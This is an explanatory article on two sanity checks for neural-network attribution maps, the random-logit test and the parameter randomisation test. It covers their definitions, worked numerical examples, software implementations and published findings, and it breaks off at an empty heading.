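# Random-logit and parameter-randomisation tests in the evaluation of explanations

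## Attribution maps and the scores used to grade them

The random-logit test and the parameter randomisation test check methods that explain the outputs of neural networks. An explanation method takes a network, an input and one of the network's possible outputs, and returns an attribution map, which is an array of the same shape as the input that scores each input feature's importance to that output. For an image, the features are pixels, and people usually view the map as a heat map laid over the picture. Both tests check whether the map depends on what the network has learned. The random-logit test compares the same network's maps for two different classes. The parameter randomisation test compares the maps before and after the network's weights are replaced with random values. According to the original argument, the method is faulty if the map hardly changes.

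People use attribution maps where mistakes matter. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites work by Böhle and colleagues, who used one such method to locate evidence for Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. A map that was the same for "healthy" as for "Alzheimer's" would not help a doctor check the diagnosis.

### Logits and the choice of a class

Take an image classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph the network computes 1,000 raw scores, one per class. These are the logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, its probability is

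$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With only three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 87.6%, 11.9% and 0.6%.

Explanation methods usually start from the logit of a chosen target class, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as the quantity to explain. One reason to prefer the logit to the probability is that each probability depends on all the logits, so the probability of "cat" can rise just because the logit for "dog" has fallen.

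The target is usually the class that the network predicts, but it can be any class. For example, Sixt and colleagues made two maps for the same photograph and network (VGG-16), one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles Spaniel". An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, so each photograph has 1,000 possible maps.

A toy model shows why the maps should differ. Suppose a classifier has two input features and two classes, with logits

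$$z_{\text{cat}} = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = x_1 + 2x_2.$$

For the input (1, 2) the logits are 1 and 5, so the model predicts "dog". The simplest attribution map is the gradient, which for a linear model is the list of weights: (3, −1) for "cat" and (1, 2) for "dog". The second feature counts against "cat" and in favour of "dog", so a map that was the same for both classes would be wrong about at least one.

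The signs in a map carry information, but many displays discard it. According to Sixt and colleagues, gradient maps of colour images are usually drawn by summing the absolute values of the gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel.

### Eight explanation methods

The gradient method takes the derivative of the chosen logit with respect to each input feature, which measures how much the logit would change if that feature changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In the toy model, this gives (3, −2) for "cat", and the two numbers add up to the logit.

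Gradients can be misleading under saturation, when a feature may have raised the logit a lot but increasing it further has almost no effect. Integrated Gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often an all-black image, to the real input, then multiplying the average by the difference between the two inputs. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. The function rises by about 0.993 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, but its gradient at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 recovers the full 0.993.

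SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the input, each with random noise added, to produce a less speckled map. Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the network has reduced the image to a stack of coarse grids. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class logit over that grid, sums the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The resulting blurry map is then enlarged to the size of the image.

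The other three methods change the backward pass (backpropagation), which computes gradients one layer at a time, starting at the output. Many networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and output zero otherwise. Guided Backpropagation follows the ordinary gradient calculation but also sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) takes the logit as the total "relevance" and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. LRP has several rules for dividing relevance. The simplest gives the same map as gradient times input on networks of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, while LRP-α1β0 counts only positive contributions. A result about one rule therefore may not hold for another, which researchers sometimes overlook.

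DeepLIFT runs the network on both the real input and a reference input, such as a blurred copy of the photograph. It then passes the differences in activation between the two runs back through the network, tracking positive and negative contributions separately. Its attributions add up to the difference between the two runs' logits.

### Grading without an answer key

Researchers can grade a classifier against the labels on its test photographs, but they have no such labels for attribution maps. To write one, a researcher would have to know which pixels the network relied on and how much, which is what the map is supposed to show. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. They add that without a way to verify the map, nobody can verify a score for it either.

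Even complete knowledge of the model may not determine a single correct attribution. Sarpong and Commey consider $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly, (½, ½). With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second feature, (0, 1). Both attributions are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

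People also can't tell whether an attribution map is accurate by looking at it. If a classifier says "dog" and the map highlights the grass behind the animal, the map may be wrong, or the network may have learned to recognise dogs by the grass around them. A map that highlights the dog can likewise mislead if the network in fact used the grass. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about visual inspection in general. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the parameter randomisation test, found that a plain edge detector, which involves no network, produces pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

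Sarpong and Commey describe one partial solution for text classifiers. Researchers plant known shortcut words in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether an attribution method ranks those words near the top. This gives something close to a true answer, but only for models with a planted shortcut.

For ordinary models researchers fall back on quality estimators, which measure some property that a good explanation ought to have. Hedström and colleagues write the general form in two steps. An explanation method $\Phi$ takes an input $x$, a model $f$ and a class $y$ and returns a map $e$. An estimator $\Psi$ takes the method together with the same three things and returns a single number $q$:

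$$\Phi(x, f, y) = e, \qquad \Psi(\Phi, x, f, y) = q.$$

Both also have settings, such as how many pixels to delete at a time. There are many estimators. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, while Hedström and colleagues work with five families.

- Faithfulness estimators alter the features that the map ranks highly and measure how far the model's output moves.
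- Robustness estimators change the input very slightly and measure how far the map moves. It should barely move if the output stays about the same.
- Localisation estimators measure how much of the attribution falls on the object, using a box or outline from the dataset.
- Complexity estimators measure whether the map concentrates on a few features or spreads over many.
- Randomisation estimators introduce randomness where it ought to matter and measure how far the map changes. The random-logit test and the parameter randomisation test both belong here.

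Whether a high or low score is better depends on the estimator. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) treats low scores as better for its robustness and randomisation estimators and high scores as better for the rest. This is not a general rule, because a low score is also better for Pixel-Flipping, a common faithfulness estimator that measures the area under a curve that should fall quickly.

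More seriously, estimators that are supposed to measure the same property can disagree. Hedström and colleagues compared three explanation methods on a digit classifier using two faithfulness estimators, and the gradient method came first on one and last on the other. One reason is that an estimator may suit some kinds of map better than others. *NObSP* (2026) deletes whole regions when grading Grad-CAM-style maps, arguing that deleting single pixels does not match such coarse maps, and concludes that no single metric is neutral across families of methods. Researchers have therefore begun to test the estimators themselves, a practice known as meta-evaluation.

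### How similar are two maps?

Both randomisation tests come down to comparing one map with another, and most studies use one of two similarity measures.

Spearman rank correlation looks only at order. It ranks the features in each map from highest to lowest and measures how well the two rankings agree. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

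$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two maps rank the features identically, and −1 means that one ranking is the exact reverse of the other. A value of 0 means that the ranking in one map doesn't, on the whole, help predict the ranking in the other.

Taking absolute values before comparing two attribution maps can greatly change their rank correlation. Consider two maps of four features, (8, −6, 3, −1) and (7, 5, −4, −2). With the signs kept, their rank correlation is 0.2, which suggests that they are only weakly related. Without the signs they become (8, 6, 3, 1) and (7, 5, 4, 2), which rank the features in the same order, so the correlation is 1. The signs distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and removing them leaves only how strongly each feature matters.

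Adebayo and colleagues reported results both with and without taking absolute values of the maps. Practice still varies. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) grades its maps with Quantus, a software library of estimators, and turns off the library's absolute-value step for every metric but one.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing, and compares the maps patch by patch. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give the formula for a patch at the same position in maps $A$ and $B$:

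$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\,v_{AB}}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}.$$

Here $m_A$ and $v_A$ are the mean and variance of the patch in map $A$, $m_B$ and $v_B$ are the same for map $B$, and $v_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the range of the values. The score for the whole map is the average over patches.

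Identical patches score 1. If the patches vary independently, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to 0, so the score is too. A negative score normally means that one patch is bright where the other is dark. In signed maps, however, two patches can also have means of opposite sign, which makes the first factor negative. If both factors are negative, the score is positive.

Unlike Spearman correlation, SSIM depends on which pixels are neighbours. It also depends on the maps' scale, so multiplying one map by ten changes the SSIM but not the ranks used by Spearman correlation. Researchers therefore normalise the maps first. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled theirs to between −1 and 1, while Hedström and colleagues divide each map by the square root of its mean squared value.

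Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with Gaussian noise. The average Spearman correlation was −0.0005 with signs and 0.0003 without, and the average SSIM was 0.0003, so unrelated maps score about 0. Two maps that explain the same prediction won't necessarily score near 1. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues in which the median Spearman correlation between different methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

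Both tests count low similarity as good, but a score of −1 is no better than 0, because a map that has only changed sign contains the same information as before. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer of a network sometimes flipped the sign of an LRP map and did little else, so they also computed the SSIM for the inverted map and kept the higher of the two scores.

### Three meanings of "random"

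The word "random" refers to three different things in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

A "random logit" is the trained network's real score for a randomly chosen class. The researcher draws another class, say "teapot", and uses the explanation method to produce a map for it. The photograph, the weights and all 1,000 logits stay the same.

The parameter randomisation test uses networks with some or all of their weights randomised, which removes some or all of what they learned. These networks still compute logits, and an explanation method can still produce a map from them, but if all the weights are random, the logits reflect no training.

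A random map is an array of random numbers with the same shape as a real attribution map, generated without a network or an explanation method. Researchers compare real maps against it. Adebayo and colleagues filled theirs with Gaussian noise.

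## The random-logit test: explaining a class the model did not predict

The random-logit test checks whether an explanation method's map depends on the class that the user picks. For a single photograph it works as follows:

1. Run the trained network on the photograph and note the predicted class, say "Persian cat".
2. Produce the attribution map for that class.
3. Draw a different class at random, say "teapot".
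4. Produce the map for "teapot" from the same photograph, with the same network, method and settings.
5. Measure how similar the two maps are.

Low similarity is the desired result. A method whose maps stay nearly the same whichever class it explains is class-insensitive.

Hedström and colleagues write the test as a correlation between the two maps:

$$\Psi_{\text{RL}} = \text{corr}\big(\Phi(x, f, \hat{y}),\ \Phi(x, f, y')\big).$$

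Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, $y'$ is the other class, and the remaining symbols mean the same as before. Other versions use SSIM instead of the correlation.

A single draw gives only a rough estimate of what one would get by comparing the predicted class with every other class. With $C$ classes, that full average is

$$\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \neq \hat{y}} \text{corr}\big(\Phi(x, f, \hat{y}),\ \Phi(x, f, c)\big).$$

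This takes 1,000 maps per photograph for an ImageNet classifier, whereas the random draw takes two. The noise from the draw mostly averages out over a few hundred photographs, but the score of any one photograph still depends on which class is drawn. For a photograph of a spaniel, the draw could be a teapot or another breed of spaniel.

### A worked example

Suppose a linear classifier has four input features and two classes, A and B. The gradient map for each class is its list of weights, (3, 1, −2, 0) for A and (−1, 2, 0, 3) for B. The table ranks the weights within each map.

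| Feature | Weight for A | Rank | Weight for B | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 14}{4 \times (16 - 1)} = -0.4.$$

The gradient method passes easily here. Its score is the same on every input because the gradient of a linear function does not depend on the input. Taking absolute values first would change the score to −0.8.

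### Versions of the test

Sixt and colleagues introduced the test in *When Explanations Lie*, first posted in 2019 and published at a machine-learning conference in 2020. They compared the map for the ground-truth (correct) class with the map for a random class and measured their similarity with SSIM, following Adebayo and colleagues.

Hedström and colleagues changed the test to explain the predicted class instead of the correct one, and replaced SSIM with Spearman correlation to make the scores comparable with those of their parameter randomisation test. They also kept the signs of the maps in their experiments.

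The choice between the correct and the predicted class matters only when the network is wrong. ResNet-18, a small and widely used network, misclassifies about 30% of the ImageNet validation photographs. For those, the original version compares two classes that the network did not predict.

Several software toolkits include the test. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* runs it on ResNet-18, using the absolute values of gradient maps. The user supplies the class to explain, the number of classes and the similarity measure, which is SSIM in the tutorial. The test returns one score per image, with no average over the dataset. The library warns that the result is likely to be sensitive to the similarity measure and that taking absolute values may destroy information. According to Quantus' *User guidelines*, the metrics' creators have not verified the library's implementations,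 which may differ from the originals.

For each image, the *Random Logit Metric* in the Xplique toolkit draws one class other than the true one and computes the SSIM between the explanation maps for the two classes. It then returns the mean over the dataset. The toolkit fixes the random seed by default, so repeated runs draw the same classes, but a different seed could give a different score.

A related metric in MindSpore, Huawei's deep-learning framework, compares the maps for the classes with the highest and lowest outputs, so it needs no random draw. It converts the correlation $r$ between the two maps into $(1 - r)/2$, so that higher is better. Identical maps score 0, uncorrelated maps score 0.5 and exactly opposite maps score 1. A method can therefore get the top score by only flipping the sign of its map between the two classes.

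| Version | First map | Second map | Similarity | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixt and colleagues | Correct class | Random class | SSIM | Low |
| Hedström and colleagues | Predicted class | Another class | Spearman correlation | Low |
| Quantus tutorial | Class supplied by the user | Another class | SSIM | Low |
| Xplique | Correct class | Random other class | SSIM | Low |
| MindSpore | Highest output | Lowest output | Rescaled correlation | High |

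Scores from different rows are not comparable, because an SSIM of 0.5 does not mean the same thing as a Spearman correlation of 0.5, and one cannot be converted into the other.

### What the test found in 2020

Sixt and colleagues used VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They computed their results on 200 validation images.

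Most methods that modify the backward pass, such as LRP-α1β0, produced almost identical maps for the correct class and the random class, with an SSIM very close to 1. The other methods had SSIMs between 0.4 and 0.8. Among the methods that modify the backward pass, only DeepLIFT passed the test. The simplest LRP rule also avoided the problem.

The "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" maps illustrate how similar the maps in the first group were. Sixt and colleagues made both with LRP-α1β0, scaled them to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. The L1 norm of the difference, which measures its overall size, was 0.000371, so the two maps would have looked identical to a viewer. This similarity is a mathematical result of how these methods combine contributions across many layers.

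Few people had noticed this fault, partly because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, it is easy to blame the network when a map looks unreasonable. The fault is also hard to see on the standard datasets, because photographs in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 generally show one labelled object. A method that highlights the main object regardless of the class being explained will therefore look right when that class is the correct one. The random-logit test exposes such a method by explaining a class whose object is probably not in the picture.

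Sixt and colleagues also allow that the fault may not matter for some uses. For example, they think local, low-level features are enough in the brain scans that Böhle and colleagues studied, because these features predict Alzheimer's disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence. This is a reason to use the map as a guide to where signs of disease are, but not to treat it as an explanation of why the network chose one diagnosis over the other.

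### Must different classes have different maps?

Sixt and colleagues justify the test in one sentence: since the logit determines the predicted class, the map should change with it. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network computes a different logit for each class.
2. Different logits rest on different evidence in the input.
3. A faithful map shows the evidence behind the logit it explains.
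4. Therefore, faithful maps for different classes differ.

The second premise does not follow from the first. If the logit for "dog" were always the logit for "cat" minus 5, the two logits would never be equal, but they would depend on the pixels in the same way, so their gradient maps would correctly be identical.

Real classifiers are rarely that extreme, but their classes share evidence. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, and fur and floppy ears are evidence for many of them. Networks that sort climate maps by decade have a similar problem, because maps from neighbouring decades look alike.

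The four-feature classifier shows that shared evidence can raise the score of a correct method. For the input (1, 4, −1, −1), the logits are 9 for A and 4 for B, so the network predicts A. Gradient times input gives (3, 4, 2, 0) for A and (−1, 8, 0, −3) for B. These attributions are exact for a linear model, since setting any feature to zero lowers the logit by that feature's attribution. But the rank correlation between the two sets of attributions is 0.8, mainly because the second feature is the strongest evidence for both classes. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that the method largely ignored the class.

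Another problem with comparing logits is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we add (20, 10, 0, −10) to the weights of both classes, they become (23, 11, −2, −10) for A and (19, 12, 0, −7) for B. The classifier still gives the same probabilities for every input, but the two gradient maps now rank the features identically, so the random-logit score rises from −0.4 to 1.

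Training is unlikely to produce such a large component common to all the classes. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, and under plain gradient descent the updates from this loss to the last layer's weights sum to zero over the classes. High scores are more likely to come from related classes, such as breeds of dog. Still, the example shows that the test measures a property of the logits that need not affect any prediction.

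### Removing the shared evidence

Another approach is to explain why the network chose one class over the others. *Reproducibility review of “Why Not Other Classes?”* (2025) re-examines a method of this kind that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022. It starts from any existing explanation method and subtracts a weighted average of the maps for the other classes:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \phi^s.$$

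Here $\phi^t$ is the original map for the target class $t$. The weights $\alpha_s$ are the softmax of the logits of all classes except $t$, so they add up to 1, and classes with higher logits get larger weights.

Because the weights add up to 1, anything common to all the maps cancels. In the four-feature example, the contrastive gradient map for A is (3, 1, −2, 0) minus (−1, 2, 0, 3), which is (4, −1, −2, −3). Adding the same vector to both sets of weights doesn't change this map.

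For gradient maps, this contrast is closely related to the gradient of the probability. If $p_t$ is the probability of class $t$ and $z_t$ its logit, then

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big).$$

The part in large brackets is the contrastive map, and the factor in front only changes its scale. So explaining the probability instead of the logit also removes any evidence that all the classes share.

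However, this does not make the test easier to interpret. When the network is confident, the predicted class is by far the strongest competing class for every other class. The contrastive map for "teapot" is then roughly the "teapot" map minus the map for the predicted class, "Persian cat", so it contains a sign-reversed copy of the map the test compares it with. With only two classes, the contrastive map consists entirely of this reversed copy.

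### Two classes

If a network has two classes, their probabilities add up to 1. Whatever raises one must lower the other by the same amount, so

$$\nabla p_2 = -\nabla p_1.$$

In the four-feature example, the two probability gradients are proportional to (4, −1, −2, −3) and (−4, 1, 2, 3), so their Spearman correlation is −1. Taking absolute values turns both maps into (4, 1, 2, 3), and the correlation becomes +1.

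The gradient method is correct in both cases. The same pixels determine the choice between "healthy" and "Alzheimer's", for instance, and only the direction of their influence changes. But taking absolute values changes the score from the lowest possible value to the highest, +1. A method that ignored the class would also score +1, so the version without signs cannot distinguish it from a correct one.

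SSIM is hard to interpret here. Two exactly opposite maps score close to −1 in patches where the values average about zero, but close to +1 in patches whose mean is far from zero, so the overall score depends on how many patches of each kind the maps contain.

Explaining logits avoids the exact reversal, as the −0.4 in the worked example shows. But evidence for one of two classes tends to be evidence against the other, so their logit maps may still be nearly opposite. Many two-class networks also have only one logit, whose sign decides the class, so there is no second logit to explain. Keeping the signs and checking that they reverse is therefore more informative in a two-class problem.

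### What a score can be compared with

The map for the random class is a reference for judging how much of the first map does not depend on the chosen class. Anything the two maps share could come from the photograph, the trained weights or the method, and may include real evidence for both classes. If the method is faithful, the random class's map is a correct explanation of a different logit, not an example of a bad explanation.

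For this reason a score of 0 is not a realistic target. In most classifiers, the logits differ only in their last-layer weights. The gradient for class $c$ is

$$\nabla z_c = J^\top w_c,$$

where $w_c$ holds the last-layer weights for that class and $J$ contains the derivatives of the last hidden layer with respect to the pixels. $J$ is the same for all 1,000 classes. If the network is insensitive to some region of the photograph, that region will be blank in every gradient map. Even the methods that passed in 2020 scored well above 0.

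The random-logit test has no agreed pass threshold. Sixt and colleagues did not propose one, and didn't need to, because their two groups were far apart. Xplique's documentation gives the range of scores, −1 to 1, and which direction is better, but no threshold. More broadly, Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the whole field lacks standard evaluation protocols and consensus on metrics.

A threshold for single images would be hard to defend in any case. The Quantus tutorial lists 20 scores for one method on one network, ranging from 0.28 to 0.82 with a mean of about 0.52. That range is wider than the range across the methods that passed in 2020. Some of the variation presumably comes from the images and some from the random choice of class, but one draw per image is not enough to separate the two.

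Scores are more useful for comparing methods on the same network, images and pairs of classes. Evidence shared by two classes then affects every method, so a large gap between methods needs another explanation. The 2020 result is therefore convincing even though the second premise is weak. Most random pairs of ImageNet classes have little in common, and the gradient is by definition how the logit responds to small changes in the pixels. If the gradients for two classes differ, the two logits depend on the input differently, at least near that image, and a method that returns the same map for both has missed this difference.

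A low similarity score does not establish that an explainer is faithful, because a method that returned fresh random numbers for each class would also get a low score. Yet according to Xplique's API page for its metrics, "low similarity scores indicate faithful explainers". The toolkit's page on the random-logit metric gives a more careful interpretation, in which a low SSIM shows only that the explanations are sensitive to the class. This is desirable if the user expects them to be class-specific.

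## The parameter randomisation test: explaining a model whose weights have been replaced

The parameter randomisation test keeps the class the same and changes the network. The main procedure that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2018, cascading randomisation, starts at the output layer:

1. Produce the trained network's map for a photograph and a class, usually the predicted one.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers.
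3. Produce a new map for the same photograph and class, with the same method and settings.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Replace the weights of the next layer down as well, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the whole network is random.

This gives a curve with one similarity score per layer, and low scores are desired. The explained class stays fixed even though the randomised network will usually predict something else. For example, a researcher who started by explaining the "Persian cat" logit keeps explaining it after its value has become meaningless.

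A cascade can't isolate the effect of a single layer, because the layers randomised in earlier steps stay randomised. Adebayo and colleagues therefore also tried independent randomisation, in which they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else.

They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution (a bell curve without its tails), and a uniform distribution gave the same results. Their ImageNet classifier was Inception v3, whose layers are grouped into blocks. They randomised it one block at a time, in 17 steps, including the biases and normalisation settings.

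They compared the maps using Spearman correlation, SSIM and a third measure based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). "Gradient" here means the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not the derivative of a logit. The third measure divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. It then takes the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms, which is high if both maps have outlines running the same way in the same places. Unrelated maps usually score about 0, although two maps of uniform noise averaged 0.078.

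### A cascade through two layers

Suppose four input features feed two hidden ReLU units with weights (3, 1, −2, 0) and (−1, 2, 0, 3), and the logit is twice the first unit's output minus the second's. For the input (1, 4, −1, −1), both units are active, so the gradient of the logit is twice the first list of weights minus the second, or (7, 0, −4, −3).

The table shows what happens to this map for one possible draw of random weights. Both hidden units stay active throughout.

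| Layers randomised | Output weights | Hidden weights | Gradient map | Spearman correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, −1 | (3, 1, −2, 0), (−1, 2, 0, 3) | (7, 0, −4, −3) | 1 |
| Output | −1, 1 | (3, 1, −2, 0), (−1, 2, 0, 3) | (−4, 1, 2, 3) | −0.8 |
| Output and hidden | −1, 1 | (0, 2, 1, −2), (2, 1, −2, 3) | (2, −1, −3, 5) | 0.4 |
| Hidden only | 2, −1 | (0, 2, 1, −2), (2, 1, −2, 3) | (−2, 3, 4, −7) | −0.4 |

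The second and third rows show the cascade, and the last row shows an independent randomisation of the hidden layer. The correlations are large only because the example is small. For unrelated rankings of $n$ features, the Spearman correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.58 for four features. For the 50,176 pixels of a typical ImageNet input, it would be about 0.004 if the pixels varied independently.

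### One score for the whole cascade

Later versions of the test often reduce the curve to a single number by averaging the correlation over the layers:

$$\Psi_{\text{PR}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{corr}\big(\Phi(x, f, \hat{y}),\ \Phi(x, f_l, \hat{y})\big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $f_l$ is the network with its top $l$ layers randomised. In the small example the average is (−0.8 + 0.4)/2 = −0.2.

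Positive and negative correlations can cancel in the average, so a score near 0 does not guarantee that every correlation was near 0. The score also depends on how early the map changes. In a ten-layer network, a method whose correlation drops to 0 at the first step and stays there scores 0, while one whose correlation falls evenly from 0.9 to 0 scores 0.45, though both end with a map uncorrelated with the original.

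Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, trace this preference for an early drop to the original test, which treats a faster drop as a sign that a method is more faithful. Binder and colleagues dispute that, because much of what the lower layers compute is preserved when only the top layers are randomised.

Partly for this reason, some researchers randomise from the input layer upwards, or randomise everything at once and make a single comparison. The online metrics catalogue of DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists these variants and one by Sixt and colleagues that leaves the weights unchanged and puts a random vector into the backward pass. Software defaults also differ. According to DEEL's *Model Randomization Metric*, part of the documentation for the Xplique toolkit, the default is to randomise only the top 25% of layers, so the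 test can't show whether a map ignores the other 75%.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two further variants. The smooth version makes 50 noisy copies of the photograph, averages their maps for the trained network and for the randomised one, and compares the two averages. This reduces the advantage that noisy maps get from a test that rewards low similarity. On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the SSIM scores of gradient-based methods rose sharply, while those of Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16.

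The efficient version needs only the original network and a fully random one. It measures the relative increase in the map's complexity,

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. An increase is the desired result, on the view that a random network should produce a less orderly map. None of the ten methods in their comparison came out ahead on every network and dataset. The histogram ignores where the values are, however. If randomisation merely shuffled the pixels of a map, the score would be 0, as if the map had not changed at all.

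### What changed in 2018, and what did not

Besides Inception v3, Adebayo and colleagues tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected network. They trained these on two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing).

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed drastically once the top layer was randomised, and stayed different as the cascade continued. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed until the cascade reached the layers closest to the input. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map.

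Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps for a photograph of a bird still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values stayed fairly high. But the rank correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost immediately.

Both methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from a baseline, which explains the split. Suppose the input is (8, 4, 2, 1) and every gradient is either +1 or −1. The absolute values of gradient times input are then always (8, 4, 2, 1), so even two networks with unrelated gradients get a correlation of 1. If the signs are kept, the correlation depends on the random network's gradient signs. Reversing all of them reverses its ranking, which turns a correlation of 0.2 into −0.2. If each set of signs is as likely as its reverse, the average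 correlation is exactly 0.

Real gradients also vary in size, which weakens the effect. To check how much, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same input by two unrelated random vectors and compared the products. The input still dominated both products. One of the paper's peer reviewers doubted that this result would extend from MNIST to ordinary photographs. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a black pixel has the value zero, so its product is zero whatever the gradient. The reviewer thought the real fault of these methods was that they treat black specially.

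The result for Integrated Gradients therefore depends on how the user reads the map. Someone who looks only at which pixels are bright will see nearly the same bird from a trained and a random network, while someone who relies on the signs will get different information from each.

### Why an untrained network can outline an object

An edge detector marks where the brightness of a picture changes sharply. It uses only the picture, so its output is the same whichever network or class a researcher wants to explain. Adebayo and colleagues used it as an analogy for maps that change little after randomisation. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it as evidence that the network recognised the bird, when the outline could have come from the photograph alone.

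They also showed how an untrained convolutional network can produce edges in a gradient map. Their model slides a single 3×3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active ReLUs. In a uniform area, the neighbouring ReLUs are usually all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient changes.

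One row of pixels is enough to see this. Let the filter compute −2 times the pixel on the left, plus the pixel itself, plus 2 times the pixel on the right. If the row runs 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and continues at the same brightness on both sides, the two ReLUs at the step switch off and the rest stay on. The gradient is then

$$1,\ 1,\ 3,\ 2,\ -2,\ -1,\ 1,\ 1.$$

The filter's output is constant except around the step. The filter's weights are untrained, and many other random filters would mark the same place with different values. This filter would miss a step from dark to bright, but a network has many other filters that could detect one.

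The reviewers were not fully persuaded. One found the argument for edges in the gradient "rather hand wavy" and pointed out that some of the maps also highlighted parts of the bird that were not edges. Another noted that a one-layer convolutional network is a kind of edge detector followed by pooling, so edges in its map might be a correct explanation. The toy model shows that an outline is weak evidence of learning, but it doesn't establish that the maps of a deep trained network are only outlines.

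### The bug in the Guided Backpropagation code

Adebayo and colleagues first reported that Guided Backpropagation was unaffected by randomisation, but later corrected this in an erratum on their code page. Its maps don't depend on the weights of the higher layers, but they become distorted when the lower layers are random. The map from a fully random network still looks a lot like the photograph.

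Sixt and colleagues obtained different maps when they repeated the experiment, and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the maps for Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the cascade reached the early layers.

Before publication, a reviewer noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps matched the Guided Backpropagation maps pixel for pixel. This should have been impossible, because Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, which was zero in the top left corner of one picture. The reviewer also asked whether Guided Backpropagation had been implemented correctly.

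The correction matters most when all the weights are randomised at once. Guided Backpropagation's map does change in that case, though less than one would hope. The finding about higher layers still holds. Sixt and colleagues, using different software and a different network, VGG-16, also found that the map stayed the same after they randomised the last layer. They found the same kind of fault in several methods that the 2018 experiments had not covered, including LRP-α1β0.

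### Training on shuffled labels

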